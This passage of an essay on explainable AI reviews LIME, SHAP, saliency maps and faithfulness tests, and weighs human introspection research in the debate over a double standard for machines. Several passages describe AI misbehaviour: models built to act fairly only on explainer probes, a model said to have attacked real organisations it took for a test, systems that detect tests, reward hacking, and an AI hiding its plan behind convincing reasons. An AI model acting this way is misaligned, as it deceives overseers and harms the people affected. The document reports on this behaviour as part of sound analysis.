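Companies could get around either rule by changing the system. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) studies hybrids that decide some cases by readable rules and pass the rest to a black box. These hybrids can be very accurate when the black box decides most cases. A lender could describe such a system as partly interpretable even if readable rules decided few of its applications. A bank could also add applicants' letters to the inputs, since no readable model can match a black box at interpreting free text. A regulator could then ask the bank to run its model with and without the letters to show how much accuracy they add.

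## Explanations computed for a model after it has decided

A bank that keeps its black-box model can still give applicants reasons by having a second program compute them after the model has decided. Rudin thinks such explanations are either redundant or unreliable. Researchers can test how unreliable they are.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg. Suppose a loan model refuses someone because of their postcode. An explanation that cites high debts is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would cite the postcode, and if the loan officer found that reason absurd, the bank would have learned of a possible fault in its model.

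### How the main methods work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced *LIME*, which imitates a black box in the neighbourhood of one case. To explain why a classifier put a message in a certain category, the program does the following:

1. It makes many altered copies of the message by deleting random words.
2. It runs the classifier on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
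4. It fits a simple formula that adds up a score for each word and uses only a few words.

The formula *g* in step 4 minimises the sum of *π*(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over the altered copies *z*, where *f* is the classifier and *π*(*z*) is the weight of each copy. The few words and their scores are the explanation. They have to match the classifier only near this message, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if the classifier behaves irregularly even there, there may be no faithful formula of this kind.

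*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed *SHAP*, which uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. In a credit model, SHAP divides the gap between an applicant's score and a starting score among the facts about the applicant.

Suppose the score is 50 with no data, 42 with the applicant's income only, 30 with the debt only and 20 with both. The effect of each fact depends on which one comes first:

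| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 50 to 42: −8 | 42 to 20: −22 |
| Debt, then income | 30 to 20: −10 | 50 to 30: −20 |
| Average | −9 | −21 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the fall of 30. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only numbers that meet three conditions: the numbers and the starting score add up to the output, a missing fact gets zero, and a fact's number never falls if the model changes so that the fact contributes more. Ten facts can come in 3,628,800 orders, so programs usually estimate the averages from a sample of the orders.

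For images, the usual explanation is a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that mattered to the model's decision. The simplest version computes ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the score *S* for a label such as "bird" changes as pixel *x*ᵢ changes. Training computes similar derivatives, but with respect to the weights. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses a late layer of the network and highlights whole regions.

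A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with £3,000 more income, you would have got the loan". A program can find one by running the model on altered applications until the decision changes. Because the program has tested the change, the explanation is true of the model at least until the bank retrains it, which partly explains its appeal as a legal remedy. But many different changes may reverse the same decision, and a single explanation reveals little about how the rest of the application affected it.

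### What −9 and −21 tell the applicant

The applicant learns that, on one reasonable way of dividing up the shortfall, debt accounts for more of it than income does. Paying off the debt would not necessarily add 21 points. The score might not change until the debt falls below some threshold, or the model might give low scores to people with no debts because they have no repayment history. The numbers also don't show that the model is right to count debt so heavily.

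They also depend on choices the applicant cannot see. The starting score of 50 is an average over some group of people. If the bank used only approved applicants, whose average might be 70, the numbers would have to add up to −50 for the same application and model.

Another choice is how to run the model on "only the income", since most models cannot run with a missing value. The program has to fill in the applicant's debts with values from other customers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, explains that the program can take these values from customers in general or only from those who resemble the applicant in the facts already known. The two approaches agree only if the facts are independent of one another.

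Suppose birthplace is on the form, the model ignores it, and foreign-born applicants tend to have lower incomes. The first approach gives birthplace a value of zero, while the second can give it a negative value for a foreign-born applicant, because knowing that someone was born abroad lowers the score one would expect them to receive. Both values are correct but measure different things, so the regulator who asks about place of birth could easily misread either one without being told which approach the bank used.

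### Early tests of faithfulness

If someone destroys what a network has learned, a faithful explanation of its outputs should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps do this in two ways. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

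Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed this check, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps however much of the network the researchers had scrambled. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Someone who saw a neat outline of a bird might well have thought that the network had based its decision on the bird. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports that Yona and Greenfeld later showed that the results of such checks depend on the data, so passing them is weak evidence in a method's favour.

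LIME and SHAP have a different weakness, because they run the model on artificial inputs. An application that combines one person's income with another's debts may look unlike any real one, and a model can be trained to detect the difference. A dishonest lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but treats the artificial ones fairly, much as Volkswagen's software turned on full emissions controls only during tests. Slack and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind in 2020. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) says these attacks can make LIME and SHAP produce arbitrary explanations.

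Even an honest model can defeat SHAP. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that its numbers need not reveal how the model would respond to a change. The idea is easiest to see in a model that uses income alone. SHAP's numbers have to add up to the whole gap, so income gets

*φ* = *f*(*x*) − average of *f*

where *f*(*x*) is this applicant's score. Now redraw the model's curve around the applicant's income, so that it rises, falls or stays flat but still passes through the same score. Then adjust the curve far away from that income to keep the average the same. The value of *φ* has not moved, although in one version a pay rise helps and in another it hurts. The result carries over to many inputs because, in a model that simply adds up separate curves, SHAP gives each input the number it would get on its own. It also applies to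 *Integrated Gradients*, a relative of the saliency map with the same two properties.

The theorem covers the worst case among all models a flexible enough method could produce, and explanations might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the explanations to predict whether raising an input would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to chance on images.

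Their alternative is to run the model many times. A bank that wants to know whether a higher income would help this applicant can enter higher incomes and look at the scores.

### What newer tests have found

Faithfulness is hard to test because the correct explanation is usually unknown. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, avoided this problem by explaining a model that people can already read. They used an explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model described earlier, to identify people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to an American health survey. They then used SHAP and LIME to rank the model's inputs by importance and compared the results with the true ranking.

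SHAP put about 86% of pairs of facts in the right order with 25 sampled explanations, and about 94% with 500. LIME stayed at about 81% however many explanations the researchers computed, and its ten highest-ranked facts included only about six of the true top ten. These rankings average over many people, so the explanation any one person receives may be less accurate. The readable model was about as accurate as the nine others in the study, so a clinic would not have gained accuracy by using a black box and then explaining it.

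*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME both did far better than random scores, by a margin that depended on the data. Their explanations failed the paper's faithfulness test 6% of the time for models predicting house prices. For models predicting wine quality from eleven correlated chemical measurements, SHAP's explanations failed 26% of the time and LIME's 20%. LIME is also unstable. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), its explanations varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's across repeated runs on the same case.

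Results for language models are weaker. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 sparse-autoencoder features and then altered those features to measure the effects. SHAP's scores had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effects, but the researchers detected no correlation with the direction. The weights of a simple linear probe predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

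SHAP therefore gives a fair idea, at least on average, of which facts matter in an ordinary table of data. But it is a poor guide to what would happen if one of those facts changed, which is mostly what the applicant wants to know.

### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always tried more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a refused loan where one method showed that a bankruptcy had contributed to the refusal and another showed that it had counted against refusal. In a separate study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite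 method, or did not know what to do.

Explanation methods still disagree about which parts of an image influenced a model's decision. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on blood images. On average, the area highlighted by both methods in a pair was 58% of the area highlighted by at least one of them. In one image, Grad-CAM highlighted a stain at the edge, LIME highlighted the parasite, and SHAP highlighted areas throughout the image. Grad-CAM best matched the parasites that people had marked, but this tests whether a map looks plausible to people, not whether it shows what the network relied on. If the network had relied on stains, a faithful map would have scored badly.

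Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two criteria for deciding when an explanation deserves trust. The first applies to each method separately. It should give similar explanations for similar cases, and different explanations for clearly different ones. Formally, the first half of this requires that

if *d*′(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) < *ε*, then *d*(*X*(*z*ᵢ), *X*(*z*ⱼ)) < *δ*

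where *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ are two cases with their outputs, *X* gives the explanation, *d*′ and *d* measure how far apart the cases and the explanations are, and *ε* and *δ* are tolerances that depend on the context. The maps that survived the scrambling of a network fail the second half, in the version that compares models instead of cases. Schuster and Boge's other criterion is that several methods with the same goal should agree about the same case, and should not go on agreeing when the cases or models differ.

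They present these as necessary conditions and accept that consistent explanations may still be wrong. The second criterion depends on the methods being independent. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial inputs, so a model built to fool one may fool the other, and their agreement would then be weak evidence. Disagreement does not always mean that one method is wrong. Sarpong and Commey trace much of it to methods that compute different quantities. They want anyone who publishes such an explanation to report the assumptions behind it, including the comparison group and the treatment of missing facts.

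### From the model to the world

Suppose these problems were solved, and a hospital had a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation of it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this would still not justify a claim about how disease works:

1. Reliability shows that the model's predictions match what happens in the world.
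2. Faithfulness shows that the explanation matches the model.
3. Neither shows that the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes.
4. So the two together do not justify a claim about causes or mechanisms in the world.

The pneumonia model was right about asthmatic patients under the usual care, and a faithful explanation would have shown that asthma lowered the score. Someone who concluded that asthma protects against pneumonia would have been badly wrong. A more precise explanation would not have helped, because neither the model nor the explanation included the fact that these patients received intensive care.

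A model that predicted correctly under every condition, including after a change of treatment, might have to reflect the causes. But that is a much stronger requirement than accuracy on ordinary records, and meeting it takes experiments on patients. Oh and Jin accept a more modest use of explanations in science, as a source of hypotheses, provided that researchers check them against existing theory or new experiments.

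Their argument does not apply to explanations of the model itself, such as an answer to a loan applicant who asks why the bank's model refused the loan. It applies if the applicant or the bank treats that answer as a discovery about what makes people default.

### What explanations do to their readers

A doctor or loan officer might use an explanation to decide when to overrule an AI system. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles to see whether explanations improve people's decisions. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people who received the advice alone by only 0.09, which would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. This gain from adding explanations was 0.05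 in the most carefully conducted studies, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.28 in those with a high risk of bias. It did not differ significantly between types of explanation, which included scores for individual facts, similar examples and counterfactuals.

Haag measured accuracy, which can rise even if people get no better at spotting bad advice. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. If people accept 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, they end up with 62 correct answers. If an explanation raises both rates to 90%, they end up with 74. Accuracy rises by 12 percentage points, although people now accept 18 wrong answers instead of 14.

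*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging each explanation by its content. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites similar findings for long written explanations, and proposes showing supporting explanations only to users whose trust in the system is low. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that when a system's decision is right but its explanation is flawed, most people try to reconcile the two before they doubt the system.

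*AI Knows Best?* also describes a more encouraging experiment, in which explanations that cited causes helped people notice that the AI was wrong. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made predictions for money and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately, and delegated more often and with better results.

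Some of the difference may be explained by whether people find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone. When people received explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they received both, it did about 0.3 standard deviations better, though the margin of error includes zero. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any of their conditions, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies may be responsible.

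If explanations need feedback to be useful, loan officers and parole boards are unlikely to benefit much from them, because they get no feedback on the people they turn down.

### Explanations as leads for developers

The strongest case for these methods comes from the people who build models. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that for one message the classifier had relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Like the asthma error, this flaw did not show up in ordinary tests, because the test messages had the same pattern.

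The developers could use LIME's explanation without trusting it. Once they suspected the word "Posting", they could count how often it appeared in the data, or delete it and see whether the classifier's answer changed. Explanations that are often wrong can still be useful if each suggestion is easy to check. On this view, even disagreement between methods helps. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool that displays several explanations side by side, treats conflicts as a sign of where an analyst should look more closely, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of testing a model.

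This defence works best when the fault looks odd to a person. Anyone can see that "Host" is irrelevant to atheism, but few would object if a hospital's model relied on chest pain, even though chest pain was misleading in the pneumonia records. An explanation with nothing strange in it also doesn't prove that the model is sound, because the method may have missed the fault.

A misleading explanation can harm an applicant much more than a developer, who may lose an afternoon following a false lead. An applicant who reads −21 as advice may spend a year paying off a debt and find that the score has barely moved. The applicant cannot check this in advance without access to the model. Before sending out such a number, the bank could run the model with a smaller debt and tell the applicant what the score would be.

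## Human explanations and the charge of a double standard

A loan officer who refuses an application usually gives a reason, and applicants rarely ask for proof that it is the real one. If people's explanations are as unreliable as those that software computes for a model, it may be unfair to demand better explanations from machines. Judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision, while some American states require companies that use algorithms in hiring to explain the steps. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research on this contrast by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

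Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, made the best-known case against holding machines to a higher standard. Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, sets it out as follows:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, the demand that they be more transparent is mistaken.
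3. So the demand is mistaken.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. But the conclusion is blunter than what Zerilli and colleagues wrote. They favour a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and object only to demands for a kind of explanation that nobody expects from people. They criticise a 2018 House of Lords committee report, which held that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. They reply that human decision-makers in the same fields can't fully explain their decisions either.

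### Reasons instead of mechanisms

Their account of what an explanation should contain comes from Dennett's theory of the *intentional stance*. Dennett distinguished three ways to explain what something does. One can describe its physics, describe how its parts work together, or take the intentional stance, which treats it as having beliefs and goals and acting sensibly on them. If someone asks why Mary stayed at home on Saturday, a good answer is that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. This answer leaves out her neurons, but it would help a friend predict that she will turn down an expensive dinner next week.

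Zerilli and colleagues think that people justify official decisions in the same way. A judge passing sentence might explain that previous convictions weighed heavily and remorse only a little, and nobody asks how the judge's brain arrived at those weights. When a machine takes over such a decision, they argue, the explanation should likewise give the facts that counted and how much they counted, or the changes that would have led to a different result. For example, a car insurer might tell a driver that doing no more than 10% of their driving at night would have earned them the cheapest rate. Zerilli and colleagues are in effect using Dennett's theory to reject the higher standard for machines that Dennett suggested in 2017.

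This settles what an explanation should be about, but not whether it is faithful. Premise 1 therefore depends on evidence that the reasons people give are often unfaithful too.

### Stockings and detergents

Much of that evidence goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked about position directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

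In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered what looked like unrelated questions. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

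People also reported influences that had not affected them. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some versions made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported. But 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the effect the others wrongly reported.

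Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, much as an outsider would, rather than looking up what actually caused it. On this view, their explanations are correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is something like an item's position on a table.

### A swapped photograph and a divided brain

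The stocking study shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not that any particular shopper was wrong to deny it, since some would have picked the pair on the right anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

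Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers counted those who mentioned it afterwards. Their reasons for choices they had not made were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real ones. Some cited a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others cited a feature of the face they had chosen, so some explanations still reflected the original reason. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) presents it as a way to resume Nisbett and Wilson's work, which had become famous without leading to a research programme.

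A vivid example of an invented reason comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In these patients, a picture shown on the left reaches only the right half, which controls the left hand but usually cannot produce speech. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described one such patient, a teenager known as P.S., in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed him a snow scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His left hand pointed to a shovel and his right hand to a chicken. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain, which produced this answer, had received no information about the snow.

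Zerilli and colleagues add evidence from the courts, citing a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors to a similar degree, although most do their best to be impartial. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to support it, then write reasons that begin with the precedent. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, so some of the least explained judgments are also the hardest to challenge.

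### How far the experiments reach

These experiments create conditions in which explanations are likely to fail. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they chose situations largely because they expected people to explain them wrongly, although their own predictions about which influences would matter were often mistaken. A shopper asked to justify a choice between identical stockings has no good reason to give. P.S. lacked a connection that other people have, so his case shows how fluently someone can explain an action without any access to its cause, but not how often this happens in an intact brain.

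Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study does not test introspection, because introspection is about the process of deciding and the shoppers were asked what caused that process. This distinction may defend the reliability of introspection, but it does little for someone refused a loan, who wants to know the kind of cause the shoppers missed.

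Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) pose a more serious challenge to choice blindness in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They suspected that many participants notice the swap but don't mention it. They had 41 people view pairs of colour photographs on a computer and choose the more beautiful one in each pair. The computer swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When they looked through all the pairs again afterwards, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at the swapped pictures, a sign of surprise, whether or not they objected. Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others had assumed that the swaps were part of the experiment.

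The effect was weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, perhaps because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Grassi and colleagues also caution that their results may not fully apply to the card-trick version, where objecting means accusing the experimenter. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach had found a similar gap between what people let pass and what they remember in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014). Their 88 participants missed about 41% of the changes the researchers made to their ratings of faces, but when later asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one only 3% of the time.

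The evidence is mixed on whether people notice more when the choice matters to them. Grassi and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that they do, but their own financial incentive made no difference, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no such effect in young people.

If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the original experiment suggested, but that doesn't make their explanations much more reliable. Of the ten participants who never objected to a swap in the first experiment, eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them, even though they knew, or at least suspected, that they hadn't chosen it.

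*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides more favourable evidence about human explanations. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine features such as its size and the traffic nearby. They then reported how much weight they had given to each feature. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80, and 0.86 when the study was repeated with different homes. For choices between films it was 0.57. Given a description of the first task, 147 decision scientists predicted, on average, a correlation of 0.44.

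Morris and colleagues also tested whether people explain themselves as an outsider would. They showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them to estimate that person's weights accurately. These observers did clearly worse than the people who made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people seem to have some information about their own decisions that someone who only watches them lacks.

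The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of influence. In the home-rental study, the researchers had listed every feature that could matter and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The list included nothing like the position of a pair of stockings. A loan officer may therefore know that income counted for more than years of employment without knowing that the applicant's suit also counted. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks human credit checkers are more likely to approve a well-dressed applicant than an unshaven one.

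Premise 1 looks strongest for hidden influences of this kind. The machine may even have the advantage here, because a bank can rerun its model on an application with only the place of birth changed, whereas a loan officer would recognise the application the second time. People do better than premise 1 suggests at explaining how they used facts they deliberately weighed. SHAP also ranks the facts in a table fairly well, so people and SHAP may perform similarly, but nobody seems to have compared them on the same decisions.

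### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

These experiments all ask whether a stated reason matches the cause of a decision already made. The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that this leaves out half of what reasons do, because giving a reason also affects later decisions:

1. People who give a reason for a decision commit themselves to acting on it.
2. Others criticise them if they don't, so they tend to regulate themselves to fit what they said.
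3. A reason that did not cause this decision can therefore help to cause the next ones.
4. Software that explains a model has no such effect on the model.
5. So human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of an opaque system, and premise 1 is false as a general claim.

Suppose a recruiter rejects someone on a hunch and says the applicant lacked experience. If the recruiter then hires someone with less experience, colleagues will complain. To avoid this, the recruiter starts checking for experience, and the stated reason becomes a real one. Now suppose a model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a separate program explains its predictions by age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices.

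Peters finds support in the choice-blindness research. When participants later saw the same pairs of faces again, they tended to choose the face they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. In another study, people who had unwittingly defended the opposite of their own view on a political question still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

However, self-regulation comes too late for the person who has already received the decision. The recruiter gave the rejected applicant a false reason, and behaving more consistently afterwards does not make that reason true of the rejection. A person who wants to challenge the decision needs to know what caused it.

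Self-regulation also depends on someone being able to spot the inconsistency. Peters takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that people mostly live up to their stated reasons. But rejected applicants do not see one another's files, so a recruiter could apply the experience rule only to people they already dislike, and no one would complain. Peters seems right that the argument works best in fields such as medicine and the courts, where colleagues check one another's decisions.

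Zerilli and colleagues could add that a model does not need a social incentive to be consistent. A model without random steps gives the same output for the same application every time until its developers retrain it. This answers part of the objection, but the explanation of a consistent model can still be consistently false. Developers could also build the missing link by making a system decide according to the reasons it reports. Peters replies that this would constrain the complex model and give up the accuracy that was the reason for using it. Rudin similarly argues that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary. Peters's reply is weaker where an interpretable model is about as accurate as the complex one.

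Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, which does not imply that opaque systems deserve no trust. In *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024), a reply to another philosopher of science, Peters stresses the similarities between human and AI opacity and argues that scientists can take responsibility for results from opaque systems. People have learned to trust someone who gives reasons, partly because that person can usually be held to them. Designers therefore need to be careful with software that offers reasons in the same style, because it may attract the same trust without anything to support it.

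### Equally opaque, but not equally strange

Hill disputes only premise 2. Two decision-makers can be equally opaque while the hidden part of one is much more dangerous than that of the other. In that case it is reasonable to ask to see more of the dangerous one.

Hill's first example comes from writers who fear that AI could destroy humanity. They imagine a system that carries out its instructions in some strange way and turns the universe into paper clips. People's decisions are opaque, but nothing hidden in them would lead anyone to choose this. Such a system would be worse if it could also give reasons as convincing as a person's, because the reasons would hide the plan from people who might have stopped it.

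Hill's other example is bias, which does not require a catastrophe. Zerilli and colleagues point out that people are biased too, so bias alone cannot justify a stricter standard for machines. Hill accepts this for the familiar kinds of bias, but worries that AI will introduce new kinds and conceal them in new ways. Suppose a loan model learns to mark down people who fill in the form late at night. This might disadvantage nurses and cleaners who work shifts, and a regulator who tests for bias by race, sex and place of birth would not find it.

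Both examples rest on the general claim that the hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, and that people have had a long time to learn how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly and differ according to their data and their makers' goals. Hill adds that if some new kind of human were as varied and unpredictable as AI, people should not entrust decisions to them either, so the stricter standard does not depend on whether the decision-maker is a machine.

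That last point brings Hill closer to the people he criticises than his paper's title suggests. Zerilli and colleagues think that standards should depend on the stakes of a decision, whoever makes it. Both sides could accept a single rule that lets people ask to see more of a decision-maker the more harm it could do and the less they know about how it tends to fail. They would then disagree mainly about the facts, such as how strange AI systems' failures are.

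The evidence favours Hill on this point. Google's image network could not picture a dumbbell without an arm, a mistake no person would make. More seriously, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real organisations that it mistook for part of a test. But Hill is too generous about people when he describes their hidden processes as safe. People share many prejudices because they are alike, and a long history of watching one another has not prevented wars or persecution. Familiarity does give people some idea of what to guard against.

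A defender of the double-standard argument can also question whether transparency is the right remedy. If the danger is strange behaviour, one might test the system more thoroughly or limit what it can do instead of requiring an explanation. This may be enough for a loan model. But tests find the failures that someone thought to look for, and a system that detects a test may not fail it, so the reply is weakest for the systems that worry Hill most.

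Setting standards according to the stakes can also lead to stricter demands than Zerilli and colleagues seem to expect. They consider the objection that one algorithm may judge millions of people, and reply that a supreme court does too. But supreme courts hear arguments from both sides and publish long reasons, which other lawyers then scrutinise. If the standard depends on how many people are affected, a model that decides loans for half the banks in a country should be compared with a supreme court rather than a single loan officer.

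### When reasons are not enough

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. One is where an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals leaves out what people most need to know. In 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed after a sensor malfunctioned and an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down. All 189 people on board were killed. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and acted sensibly to lower it. This explanation is correct, but it would not help prevent another crash. For that, engineers had to know that the system relied on a single sensor.

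Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that such explanations matter for people as well. If someone shouts obscenities because of a neurological disorder, the disorder explains it better than any belief or goal. But they see two differences between people and algorithms. Engineers can often examine an algorithm's design, while nobody can yet trace a person's intentions to the wiring of their brain. People also choose how to design algorithms, so they are more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what another person does. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that algorithms should meet a higher standard by default, although the standard can be relaxed if it would keep a valuable system out of use.

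The example is less helpful for trained models. People had written the rules of the Boeing system, so investigators could find the one that was to blame. A trained network may have no such rule, and knowing how many layers it has does not explain why it refused a loan. Zerilli and colleagues could also reply that a crash investigation and a justification serve different people. An engineer needs to know about the sensor, whereas someone refused a loan needs to know which facts counted against them. This is a good reply on behalf of the applicant, but anyone who makes it concedes that somebody should be able to look inside the system.

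The other situation arises when there are no beliefs to report. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that recognises dogs in images made up of 1,200 pixels. One of the quantities it relies on is

*x*₁⁷ · (1/*x*₂³) · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅

where each *x* is the colour value of one pixel. The network may be very accurate, but no ordinary belief, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to this quantity. Dennett allows people to ascribe a belief to a system only if doing so helps them predict what it will do. If no belief does, the intentional stance does not apply, and an explanation in terms of beliefs would be a fiction. They call such a system a *proper black box* and conclude that people have to explain it at the level of its design.

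One could reply that the intentional stance does not require every internal quantity to have a meaning. People predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win, without understanding how it scores a position. Proper black boxes may also be rarer than the example suggests, since researchers can now briefly describe what many neurons in a language model do. But they still have to check case by case whether they can describe the quantities behind a particular decision.

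Their conclusion also has a gap, because if the formula above means nothing to anyone, a design-level explanation that cites it will not mean much either. The example does support a rule against presenting such a system's decisions as if it had reasons like a person's. Whether anyone should use the system would then depend on its record, or on whether people can check its answers.

### What trust in an explanation rests on

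People trust one another's explanations because several things make a false explanation less likely, or at least less harmful, not because they have verified them. Any of these things can be missing in a particular person. For example, P.S. had no access to the reason for pointing at the shovel, and a recruiter whom nobody checks has little need to be consistent.

Questioning and sanction are the most disputed. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that having to justify decisions to others improves them much, and cite a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues. People queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone copy five pages ahead of them if the person said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, than if the person gave no reason. However, the empty reason made no difference when the person wanted to copy 20 pages. People seem to examine reasons more carefully when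 agreeing inconveniences them more.

Zerilli and colleagues also argue that machines do not need the threat of punishment, because nothing tempts them to behave badly. This argument was more plausible in 2019 than it is now, because training that rewards high scores can teach a model to exploit flaws in the scoring. Punishing a model may make no sense, but its makers can retrain or withdraw it, and a court can fine the makers.

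The grounds for trusting an explanation can be stated so that they apply to a person or a machine:

- **Some access to one's reasons.** The explainer has information about what produced the decision that an observer of its behaviour lacks. To test this, compare its account with the account of an observer who has seen the same decisions, as Morris and colleagues did.
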